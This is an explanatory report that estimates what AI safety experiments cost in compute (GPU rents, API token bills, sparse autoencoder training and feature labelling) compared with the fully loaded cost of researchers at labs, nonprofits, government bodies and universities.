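# What AI safety experiments cost in compute, compared with what researchers cost

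## How compute and staff time are put on one scale

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, error or goals their makers didn't intend. Much of it now involves experiments in which researchers train models, probe them and measure how they behave. These experiments mainly require staff time and computing power (compute). Employers pay staff by the month and pay for compute by the chip-hour or by the amount of text processed, so comparing the two requires converting both into dollars.

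The compute-to-staff ratio is the compute spending on a piece of work divided by the fully loaded cost of the staff time spent on it. The fully loaded cost is salary plus payroll taxes, benefits, equity and overheads. A ratio of 1 means that compute and staff time cost the same, and a ratio of 0.1 means that ten cents went to compute for every dollar of staff time.

### Four kinds of experiment

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and each number usually reflects many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features", chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature has one meaning that a person can understand.

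In an agentic evaluation, a model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The software that supplies the tools and memory and calls the model repeatedly is called the scaffold. Safety researchers use these evaluations to find out what a model can do (for example, break into a network) and what it tends to do when left alone.

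Model organisms are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as a habit of lying about one subject. Because they know the flaw in advance, researchers can check whether a method for detecting or removing it works. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice are used as model organisms.

Red-teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a model misbehave. People can write prompts by hand or use another model to generate thousands of attempts.

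### How researchers buy compute

The most direct way to buy compute is to rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, by the hour. Prices are usually compared using Nvidia's H100, and an H100-hour is one hour's use of one chip. Buyers can stop an on-demand rental at any time. They pay a lower rate if they reserve chips for months or years, and a still lower one for spot rental, which the provider may interrupt. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a range across sellers of $1.38 to $11.68 per H100-hour in March 2026, with the large general-purpose clouds near the top.

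Researchers who only need a model's answers can buy tokens instead of paying for chips directly. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. The model's owner charges for each token that passes through its API, the interface programs use to send requests to the model. The API is often the only way to study a leading closed model, because the company does not release the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

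Hosted fine-tuning is a middle option between renting a chip and buying tokens. The customer uploads training examples, and the provider adjusts a copy of the model on its own hardware, typically charging by the training token. The customer then pays for tokens to use the result. This saves a small team the engineering work, but it is available only for models whose owners permit it. OpenAI does not allow it for its flagship model, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, TrustList's listing of the model's terms.

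Some laboratories and universities own their clusters. IntuitionLabs puts the August 2026 price of a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000, or $31,000 to $40,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. Spread over four years of constant use, that is $0.89 to $1.14 per chip per hour. If the chips are idle half the time, each hour of use costs twice as much, $1.78 to $2.28. These figures exclude electricity, space and administrators. Ownership therefore saves money mainly for groups that can keep the machines busy, which research groups often cannot do because their demand peaks before deadlines.

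### From parameters and tokens to dollars

When a source gives GPU-hours, the conversion is one multiplication. Often it gives only the size of the model and the amount of text, and the hours have to come from an estimate of the arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Two approximations cover most cases:

- Forward pass (running the model): FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens
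- Training: FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is where the 2 comes from. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how every parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, for a total of 6. Methods that freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on skip part of the backward pass, so their total is closer to 4. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The rules leave out the computation that relates tokens to one another, so they underestimate the total for very long texts.

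The hours follow from the speed of the chip:

- GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job reaches in practice, and halving it doubles the job's compute cost. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10¹⁴. Forty percent is a reasonable figure for well-tuned training code. Hastily written research code can fall far below it, and so can generating text one token at a time, because the chip sits idle most of the time while data arrives from memory.

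At $2.50 per H100-hour, these formulas give a rule of thumb. For each billion parameters, training on a million tokens takes 15 seconds on an H100 and costs about one cent, while running the model over the same text takes five seconds and costs a third of a cent. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens therefore needs 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes 40 minutes on one H100 and costs $1.67.

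An API bill has three main parts, each with its own price:

- Bill = fresh input × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price

Cached input is text that the provider processed in an earlier request and kept for reuse. It matters a lot for agents because the scaffold sends the whole transcript back to the model at every step. Suppose a rollout has 40 steps and its transcript grows evenly to 100,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 30,000. The requests then total about 2 million input tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new.

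Anthropic's top public model costs $8 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 per million for cache reads and $40 per million for output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At these prices, the rollout costs $0.80 for fresh input, $0.38 for cache reads and $1.20 for output, or $2.38 in total. Without caching, the same work would cost $17.20, about seven times as much. A cost estimate based on a token count that doesn't separate fresh from cached input can therefore be wrong by a large factor.

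### Rents and token prices in late 2026

The rate of $2.50 per H100-hour was a reasonable middle figure in spring 2026. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April survey of what it costs to test AI systems, used it for all its conversions. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 per hour that month. It also shows that on-demand H100s had been sold out since February, so a new customer might not have been able to rent at close to the contract rate.

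By the autumn, $2.50 was a low price for an H100. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracked the posted prices of 75 providers and found a median on-demand H100 rate of $3.92 in early November, with reserved capacity at $3.26. Spot rental of chips from the H100's generation cost about 46% less than on-demand rental, which would put a spot H100 near $2.10.

Buyers seem to pay less than the median advertised rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the same week. The two samples cover different sellers, which may explain part of the gap. Still, one small cloud's own list price for an H100 was close to the index, at $2.73 on 8 October, according to Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026). The H100's "implied"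 rent had reached $2.95 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which uses an index it does not name.

| Chip | Posted on-demand median, early November 2026 (Sarı) | Implied rent, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.92 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.61 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $9.32 | $10.85 |

For the three newer chips, the implied rents are higher than the posted ones, while for the H100 they are lower. The H200 figure also jumped 14.7% in one week. Such unsteady prices suggest a thin market, so a budget for newer chips should allow for an error of 50% in either direction. A B200 has a little over twice the peak speed of an H100 and rents for two to three times as much, so a small research job saves little money by using the newer hardware.

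GPU costs computed at $2.50 scale directly with the rent, so they can be updated by multiplying by 1.1 to 1.2 for prices paid in the autumn, 1.3 for the median reserved price, or 1.6 for the median posted on-demand price. Token bills don't need this correction. Keeping $2.50 as a fixed reference makes experiments from different years comparable, and the resulting error rarely changes whether compute or staff dominates a budget.

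The two leading closed models have almost the same token prices. According to TrustList, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $40 per million of output, the same as Fable 5.2, with cached input at $0.40. Writing text into Astra's cache costs $10 per million tokens, which brings the 40-step rollout above to $2.96. For requests longer than 272,000 input tokens, the price doubles for all input and rises by half for output. Jobs that can wait in a batch queue cost half as much. This discount suits a large set of single questions better than an agent, because each of an agent's steps depends on the one before. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices at Amazon and Microsoft a day after the launch, with some regional versions costing 10% more.

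Cheaper models cost a small fraction of this. Hugging Face contrasted two older ones, Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10. For open models, whose weights anyone can download, GPU rent sets a rough lower limit on the price. Processing a million input tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model costs about 24 cents by the forward-pass rule. Generating tokens costs more per token, but still little if the machine is kept busy. Mills measured a text-writing model called Kolibri at 1,885 tokens a second. At that speed, a million tokens would cost between 14 and 53 cents on hardware renting for $0.97 to $3.62 an hour, the range of that cloud's listed prices. A rented chip that serves only one researcher's occasional prompts costs the same per hour but produces far fewer tokens, so each token costs more.

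### A worked ratio

For example, one researcher might spend a month building and testing a model organism, at a reference cost of $25,000 for the researcher's time. The researcher fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example 50 times, with different data and settings, at $1.67 a run, for a total of $83. The researcher then uses Fable 5.2 to investigate the results in 400 rollouts at $2.38 each, which adds $952. Compute costs $1,035 in total, so the ratio of compute to staff cost is 0.04.

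Raising the GPU rate from $2.50 to $3.92 adds $47 and barely changes the ratio. Switching off the cache would raise it to 0.28. Doubling the length of the project without adding experiments would halve it, so the staff cost in the denominator should include the months of reading, debugging and writing. The compute cost in the numerator should include failed and abandoned runs, as well as the tokens used by coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for the researcher. Papers seldom report these runs or tokens, so a ratio based only on published runs is usually too low.

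### List price, price paid and internal cost

The same GPU-hour can have three different prices. The list price is what a provider posts. The price paid is the list price minus negotiated discounts, discounts for long commitments and free credits. The internal cost applies to a laboratory that runs its own models on chips it owns or has under long contract, and it excludes the margin that an outside customer pays.

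Sources record different measures of cost. Price trackers such as Sarı's collect list prices and leave out negotiated contracts. Transaction indexes come closer to the prices buyers pay, as do surveys like the one behind SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which polls GPU clouds and their buyers. Research papers mostly give quantities (chips, days, tokens) or an API bill at list price. Grant budgets show what a team expected to pay and sometimes leave out donated credits. Company accounts show total spending but don't break it down by team.

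Internal cost is the hardest to estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders cannot apply the forward-pass rule to them and subtract the result from the token price. The internal figure may also be the wrong one to use. When chips are scarce, a laboratory that gives an hour of chip time to a safety experiment cannot sell that hour to customers or spend it on training, so the true cost is closer to the market price than to the cost of electricity and hardware. If the chips would otherwise be idle, at night or between large training runs, the true cost is close to the power bill.

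A rate of $2.50 per H100-hour is close to what buyers pay, whereas published token prices are list prices that include the seller's margin. Using both makes methods that rely on APIs look somewhat more expensive than methods that run on rented chips. 50% batch discounts and credits for academic groups narrow the difference for some teams but not others.

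## What a safety researcher costs an employer

In 2026, advertised salaries for AI safety researchers in the United States ranged from $150,000 to just over $500,000 a year. The full cost to the employer is higher. At frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, equity can cost more than everything else combined.

For one month, the calculation is:

- Monthly cost = (salary + payroll taxes and benefits + equity) ÷ 12 + recruitment + management + office and equipment

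### Payroll taxes and benefits

A full-time worker in US private industry cost an average of $54.00 per hour worked in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Wages made up $36.97 of this. Benefits, which include the employer's payroll taxes, made up the other $17.03, or 31.5%.

The 31.5% is a share of the total cost, so it is not the percentage to add to a salary. Dividing benefits by wages gives 46%, but that is too high for someone on an annual salary, which already includes the paid leave that the Bureau counts as a benefit. Moving the $4.40 of paid leave from benefits to wages leaves $12.63 of other benefits on $41.37 of pay, a markup of 30.5%. On average, a $100,000 salary therefore costs the employer about $130,500.

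Payroll taxes and benefits add a smaller percentage to higher salaries. In 2026, employers owe the 6.2% Social Security tax only on the first $184,500 of a salary, and health insurance costs about the same for high-paid and low-paid employees. Retirement contributions have ceilings too. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, fully matches its employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary, according to its *Careers* page. US tax law stops most employees from saving more than $24,500 a year in such a plan, so the match stops there.

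With METR's match and an assumed $25,000 a year for health and other insurance, the extra costs are:

| Yearly cost to the employer | Salary of $200,000 | Salary of $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security tax | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| Medicare tax (1.45%, no ceiling) | $2,900 | $5,800 |
| Retirement match | $16,000 | $24,500 |
| Insurance (assumed) | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $55,300 | $66,700 |
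| Total as a share of salary | 28% | 17% |

The national average therefore gives a good estimate for a researcher paid $200,000 but overstates the cost of one paid $400,000 by more than $50,000 a year.

### Recruitment, management and office

Employers also spend money on recruiting. A METR listing for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, online in December 2025, offered pay of $250,000 to $450,000 and a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate. If the new employee stays three years, the bonus adds about $580 a month. METR also pays candidates, including those it doesn't hire, for their work tests and for a trial of about two days in its office.

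FAR.AI, another Berkeley nonprofit, runs longer trials. Applicants for its *Senior Research Engineer* role take a programming test, a screening call and two interviews, then do one to two weeks of paid work. At a $200,000 salary, a trial of a week and a half costs $5,800. Three trials for each hire would cost $17,300, or $480 a month over three years. Staff also spend time interviewing and marking tests, so $1,000 a month seems a reasonable allowance for recruitment.

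If a manager costs $40,000 a month and spends half their time managing eight staff, management costs $2,500 a month per person. Another $2,000 would cover a desk, a computer and meals (METR and FAR.AI both serve lunch and dinner).

These three allowances come to $5,500 a month. They are assumptions, and probably low for a small nonprofit, which must also pay people to handle its accounts, contracts and visas and has few researchers to spread that cost over. Doubling the allowances would raise the cost of a researcher paid $400,000 by about an eighth, and of one paid $200,000 by a fifth.

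### What nonprofits and labs advertise

METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job running tests on new models that was listed online in August 2026, pays $286,000 to $503,000 a year. At the midpoint of $394,500, payroll taxes and benefits add $66,700 a year, bringing the cost to $38,400 a month. The $5,500 of monthly allowances raises the total to $43,900. The same calculation gives $34,600 a month at the bottom of the range and $53,100 at the top.

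FAR.AI's senior engineers cost much less. Its advert, online in June 2026, offers $150,000 to $250,000 a year depending on experience and location, and FAR.AI hires in most countries. If FAR.AI provides the same benefits as METR, an engineer paid the midpoint of $200,000 costs $21,300 a month, or $26,800 with the allowances.

So nonprofit status is a poor guide to what a researcher costs. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, offers $250,000 to $500,000 in its advert *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, a range much closer to METR's than to FAR.AI's. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs, and the labs' adverts support this. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, online in November 2026, offers $295,000 to $500,000, almost the same range as METR's. In 2024, METR offered research engineers less, at $180,000 to $420,000.

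Anthropic's range starts higher. Its advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, online in March 2026, offers $350,000 to $500,000. A job board's copy, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), still had $350,000 as the starting figure on 30 June. The midpoint of $425,000 comes to $41,000 a month with taxes and benefits, and $46,500 once the allowances are added. That is only 6% more than METR's cost. The large difference between a lab and a well-funded nonprofit is in equity, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's adverts give a figure for it.

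### Equity

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing can be used to estimate what a safety researcher costs. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month. Stock accounted for $1.1 billion of this, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese article on the same filing. For each of the 5,300 employees, that is about $69,200 a month in stock and $37,700 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

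The $37,700 is a useful check on the estimate from the advert, which was $41,000 before the allowances, though the two needn't match exactly. The filing covers all staff, including those in sales and support. Both totals are rounded, which could move the $37,700 by about $6,000 either way. The headcount is also from the end of a quarter in a period of fast growth, so the true cost per person was probably somewhat higher.

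If an alignment researcher receives the company's average amount of stock, the full cost is $115,700 a month. Researchers may well receive more than the average, since Kabir describes seven-figure yearly packages for AI specialists.

This figure uses the accounting cost of the stock. Accountants value an award on the day the company grants it and spread that value over the years in which the employee earns the shares. If the share price later rises tenfold, the recorded cost of that award stays the same. A new hire who gets the same number of shares at the higher price costs ten times as much in stock as the earlier employee, although the two may do the same work.

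Using the market value of the shares instead gives a much higher cost. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the 2.8 billion shares promised to staff by the $83 offer price, which works out at $43.9 million per employee. Spread over four years, that would be $914,000 a month, 13 times the accounting cost.

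The $43.9 million is a gross figure that does not subtract the set price employees with options must pay for their shares. It is also a poor guide to what a recent hire holds, because early employees pull the average up. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported that at least 400 of them will be worth $100 million or more. Most of the gain came from growth in the company's value after it granted the shares. Existing shareholders bear the cost, since their stakes shrink, but no research manager had to budget $914,000 a month to employ someone. The accounting cost is therefore the better measure of what a researcher's time costs.

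Even the accounting cost can mislead when a company has not yet listed its shares. Many private companies grant stock that employees receive only after a listing, and US accounting rules generally postpone the expense until then. Such a company's accounts understate staff costs for years, then include a very large expense in the quarter when it lists.

### Government laboratories and universities

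Public employers such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, offer no equity and usually pay lower salaries. They make up part of the difference with pensions and other benefits. Benefits account for 38.8% of the cost of employing a US state or local government worker, compared with 30.0% across private industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If paid leave is the same share of that cost as for full-time private staff, the markup on an annual salary is 44%.

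A government researcher on an illustrative salary of $150,000 a year costs $18,000 a month with the 44% markup, and $23,500 with the allowances as well. These figures are only a rough guide for a British body, because employers there pay different taxes and pension contributions.

Researchers cost even less at universities, though the difference is smaller than the difference in salaries. Suppose a US university pays a postdoctoral researcher $75,000 a year. Benefits at the average markup raise that to $97,900. Universities also add a charge to research grants for buildings and administration. An assumed charge of 50% brings the total to $146,800 a year, or $12,200 a month. If a professor who costs $25,000 a month spends half a day a week with the postdoc, the total is $14,700 a month.

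A doctoral student receives a stipend, which is meant to cover living costs during training and is not a market wage. The university often owes no payroll taxes on the stipend but has to cover the student's tuition. Assuming a stipend of $45,000, tuition and health insurance of $30,000, and the 50% charge on the stipend alone, the student costs $8,100 a month, or $10,600 with the professor's half-day. The stipend is $3,750 a month, about a third of the $10,600.

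Supervision can easily become the largest cost. If a METR researcher spent one day a week advising this student, the time would cost $8,800 a month, more than the university spends on the student before supervision. Fellowship programmes that pay trainees a stipend have the same hidden cost, so a project that looks cheap because students did the work may have used a lot of expensive senior time.

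Senior staff at nonprofits also supervise. FAR.AI expects its senior engineers to mentor colleagues and help them when they get stuck, so part of each senior salary pays for work on other people's projects. A budget should count that time once, either as the senior person's own months on the project or as a management allowance for the junior staff. Counting it both ways overstates staff costs and understates the compute-to-staff ratio.

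### How well $25,000 a month fits

The reference rate of $25,000 per researcher-month is based on METR's July 2026 assumption that people's time costs $150 an hour. METR used that figure to compare the cost of AI agents with that of people working on the same programming problem. Over a 2,000-hour work year, it comes to $300,000, or $25,000 a month.

METR chose $150 an hour to match a salary of $300,000, which it considered reasonable for a junior AI researcher, so the figure covers only pay. Adding payroll taxes, benefits and the allowances to that salary gives $35,900 a month, 44% more than the reference rate of $25,000. If $25,000 a month had to cover all of these costs, the salary would be about $180,000, which is in the lower half of FAR.AI's range and far below any salary METR, OpenAI or Anthropic advertises.

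The estimate of 2,000 working hours a year is also slightly high. Someone with 13 public holidays and four weeks of leave works about 1,800 hours. At $25,000 a month, each hour of actual work therefore costs about $165, and this rate applies when a source reports the hours people spent on a task.

| Employer | Yearly salary used | Full cost per month | Multiple of $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with average equity | $425,000 | $115,700 | 4.6 |
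| Anthropic, without equity | $425,000 | $46,500 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI, without equity | $397,500 | $44,200 | 1.8 |
| METR | $394,500 | $43,900 | 1.8 |
| Transluce | $375,000 | $42,300 | 1.7 |
| FAR.AI | $200,000 | $26,800 | 1.1 |
| Government laboratory | $150,000 (assumed) | $23,500 | 0.9 |
| University, postdoctoral researcher | $75,000 (assumed) | $14,700 | 0.6 |
| University, doctoral student | $45,000 (assumed stipend) | $10,600 | 0.4 |

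The reference rate is close to what a researcher costs FAR.AI or a government laboratory. It is roughly twice the cost of a university researcher, a little over half the cost of one at the best-paying nonprofits, and about a fifth of the cost of one at Anthropic once equity is included. Outside the frontier labs, a researcher costs most of these employers $10,000 to $45,000 a month.

Dividing a compute-to-staff ratio by an employer's multiple in the table gives the ratio for that employer. The month of work on a model organism described earlier used $1,035 of compute, for a ratio of 0.04 at the reference rate. The ratio would be 0.10 for the doctoral student, 0.02 at METR and 0.01 at Anthropic with equity. It therefore varies about elevenfold with the employer, far more than with the GPU price.

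## Training sparse autoencoders

Training one small sparse autoencoder costs about $31 in compute, the same as 11 minutes of a researcher's time at the reference rate. Google DeepMind used about $110,000 worth of compute to train a full set for a family of models.

Researchers first run a language model over a large body of text and record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. They either save the activations to disk or feed them straight into training. They then train the sparse autoencoder, usually several times, with different widths (the number of features) and sparsity levels (how many features are active on a typical token), because it is hard to predict which combination will be most useful. Finally, another model writes a label for each feature.

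### The cost of each stage

Let N be the number of parameters in the model up to the layer under study, T the number of tokens, n the length of each activation list, and M the number of features.

- Collecting activations: FLOP ≈ 2 × N × T
- Storing them, for each layer: bytes = T × n × bytes per number (4 at 32-bit precision, 2 at 16-bit)
- Training one SAE: FLOP ≈ 12 × n × M × T
- Training a sweep: FLOP ≈ 12 × n × T × (the widths of all the SAEs added together)
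- Labelling: dollars ≈ M × tokens per feature × price per token

The factor of 12 comes from the SAE's two parts. An encoder with n × M parameters turns a list of activations into features, and a decoder of the same size turns the features back into a list. Training each part takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The result is slightly too high because the language model stays frozen.

Collecting activations from one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model and training an SAE with 16,384 features on them costs $31 for 4 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the cost of a researcher-month. Each token's activations are a list of 2,304 numbers. Running the whole model over the text to collect them takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 11.1 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Training the SAE takes another 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.3 hours, for a total of 12.4 hours. Stopping each pass at the middle layer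 halves the collection time and lowers the total cost to $17.

Collecting activations accounts for most of the cost in this example, but with a larger dictionary, training the autoencoder costs more. The table gives costs for 4 billion tokens when each forward pass stops at the middle layer.

| Size of model | Collecting activations | Training 16,384 features | Training 1,048,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
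| 2 billion parameters | $14 | $3 | $201 |
| 9 billion | $64 | $5 | $313 |
| 70 billion | $486 | $11 | $716 |

Training takes more compute than collecting the activations once the dictionary has more than N ÷ 6n features. This threshold is about 72,000 features for the 2-billion-parameter model, 214,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 712,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

One pass through the model produces the activations of every layer, so covering more layers mostly adds training cost. Training an SAE with 16,384 features on each of the small model's 26 layers costs $110, including $28 for the pass. The SAEs in a sweep can also share one pass. A sweep of 30 SAEs, with five widths from 16,384 to 262,144 features and six sparsity levels at each width, costs $613, or 0.02 researcher-months. The six widest SAEs account for half of that.

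### What researchers have measured

Real runs take longer than these estimates. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each run of 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 H100-hours, or 8 H100-hours per billion tokens, compared with 3 in the small case above. At Chanin's speed, the small case would cost $80.

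An SAE has only two layers of its own, so each training step is very short and the chip can easily sit idle waiting for data. Two runs in *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) suggest how much the set-up matters. Training an SAE on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 116 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed. Training another on a slightly smaller model with the same text took 352 hours.

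A sweep can take very little compute if its SAEs share collected activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training times for 30 SAEs on each of three models, at about 500 million tokens per SAE. The 30 on Gemma 2 2B took 17 hours on two A800s, which are about as fast as A100s. If the layer was near the middle of the model, running the model separately for each SAE would have needed almost the chips' full peak speed, so the SAEs probably shared activations.

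*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) covers a related tool, the crosscoder, which finds features shared by several models or by several stages of one model's training. Comparing two stages took about 6 hours on one A100.

| Work | What the researchers trained | Chip time | Cost at the reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | One crosscoder, 0.4 billion tokens | 6 A100-hours | $5 |
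| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B | 34 A800-hours | $28 |
| Chanin | One SAE on Gemma 2 2B | 12 H100-hours | $30 |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B | 120 A800-hours | $100 |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One SAE on Qwen3-1.7B | 116 A100-hours | $97 |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One SAE on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 A100-hours | $293 |

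Even the most expensive of these jobs costs only as much as 0.012 researcher-months, or less than two hours of a researcher's working time. These costs count three A100- or A800-hours as one H100-hour.

Testing SAEs can cost more than training them. Chanin's 16 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B took about 84 H100-hours to train and 500 to 650 to evaluate, with the evaluations costing $1,250 to $1,625. The evaluations took this long because Chanin was testing whether the standard benchmarks can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, which required scoring snapshots from throughout training. On two of the benchmarks, scores got worse as training went on. On many of the others, the random seed affected scores more than small changes to the SAE's design did. A team comparing similar SAEs therefore needs to train and test several seeds of each, which multiplies the cost of both.

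The compute for a whole paper of this kind still costs little compared with a researcher's salary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) puts its reported experiments at 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, excluding exploratory runs. (A transcoder is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate one step of the model's computation instead of copying its input.) An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the experiments cost $2,500 to $3,000 at the reference rate, or 0.10 to 0.12 researcher-months.

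### Gemma Scope

Training SAEs becomes expensive when a team covers every layer of several models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind covered every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion one. They trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Counting versions at different sparsity levels, they released over 2,000.

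"Gemma Scope" reports that training its suite of sparse autoencoders took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the suite took at least 6 × 10²². On H100s at 40% utilisation, that is about 44,000 hours and $110,000, the cost of 4.4 researcher-months.

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), training the suite took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to produce that model's training labels with a larger model. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard rule. Fifteen percent of that is 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, within 10% of the estimate from the GPT-3 comparison.

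A third estimate applies the training formula to the widths, layers and token counts that Lieberum and colleagues list, which gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOP altogether for training one SAE of each kind. The team released each kind at four to five sparsity levels, so the total is 5 to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Collecting the activations accounted for less than 2% of this total because the team saved and reused them. Running the model again for each SAE would have added about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or $140,000, and more than doubled the cost.

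DeepMind used its own chips, Google's TPUs, so $110,000 is what an outsider would have paid for the same computation. That figure may be a little high, because Lieberum and colleagues measured 50.8% utilisation on one of their set-ups, and at that rate the cost would be $86,000.

The paper has ten authors. If they averaged three months each on the project, staff time cost $750,000 at the reference rate and the compute-to-staff ratio was 0.15. All the training cost less than one month of an Anthropic researcher's time, estimated earlier at $115,700 including equity.

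### Storing the activations

For Gemma Scope, DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes. Standard cloud storage has a list price of roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping them would cost $450,000 a month, as much as employing 18 researchers. Storing them for a week would cost about as much as all the training.

Yet Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. The disagreement seems to come from the price of disks. Activations from one location in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. Generating them again costs $256, while storing them for ten days costs $730 at the cloud rate. But a company that buys hard drives at, say, $20 a terabyte and uses them for five years pays only $12 for those ten days, excluding servers and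 electricity. Their claim therefore holds for short periods on owned disks, but not at cloud list rates, where a team would need to reuse the data about nine times a month to justify keeping it.

Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk to keep a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B supplied with data. They built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training jobs. This took engineering time that a small group might not have.

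The alternative is to stream activations, generating them during training and then discarding them. *Llama Scope* (2024) used streaming to train a suite of 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One A100 was enough to train an SAE this way, but separate jobs repeated the same passes through the model. Streaming is the better choice for a single SAE or a small sweep if storage is rented.

### Labelling the features

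A trained SAE's features have numbers but no labels. To label one, researchers show a language model the passages where the feature is most active and ask for a description. They then score the description, usually by asking a model to use it to predict where the feature will be active.

In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a much higher cost per feature, at about $50 for 540 features. Scoring accounted for $45 of that, with two methods that each used 100 examples per feature.

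*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) compares published estimates of the cost of scoring explanations with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the cost of using Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed answers instead of writing text. In detection, the scorer judges whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activity on every token, which costs much more.

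| Labelling or scoring method | Per 100,000 features | For 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with Jev (Chen) | $58 | $10 |
| Llama 3.1 (EleutherAI) | $87 | $14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (EleutherAI) | $567 | $93 |
| Detection with a Llama model (Chen) | $588 | $96 |
| Simulation with Jev (Chen) | $931 | $153 |
| Simulation with a Llama model (Chen) | $3,600 | $590 |
| Descriptions and two kinds of scoring (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*) | $9,300 | $1,520 |

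Most of these methods cost more than the $31 it takes to train a dictionary of 16,384 features. They also cost more than training at larger scales. Gemma Scope has over 30 million features, not counting the extra sparsity levels. Scoring all of them by detection would cost about $176,000, or 7 researcher-months, with a Llama model, and $17,400 with Jev.

Most researchers can avoid this expense by labelling only a sample of features, or only those that appear in their results. *Llama Scope* used GPT-4o to describe and score 768 features.

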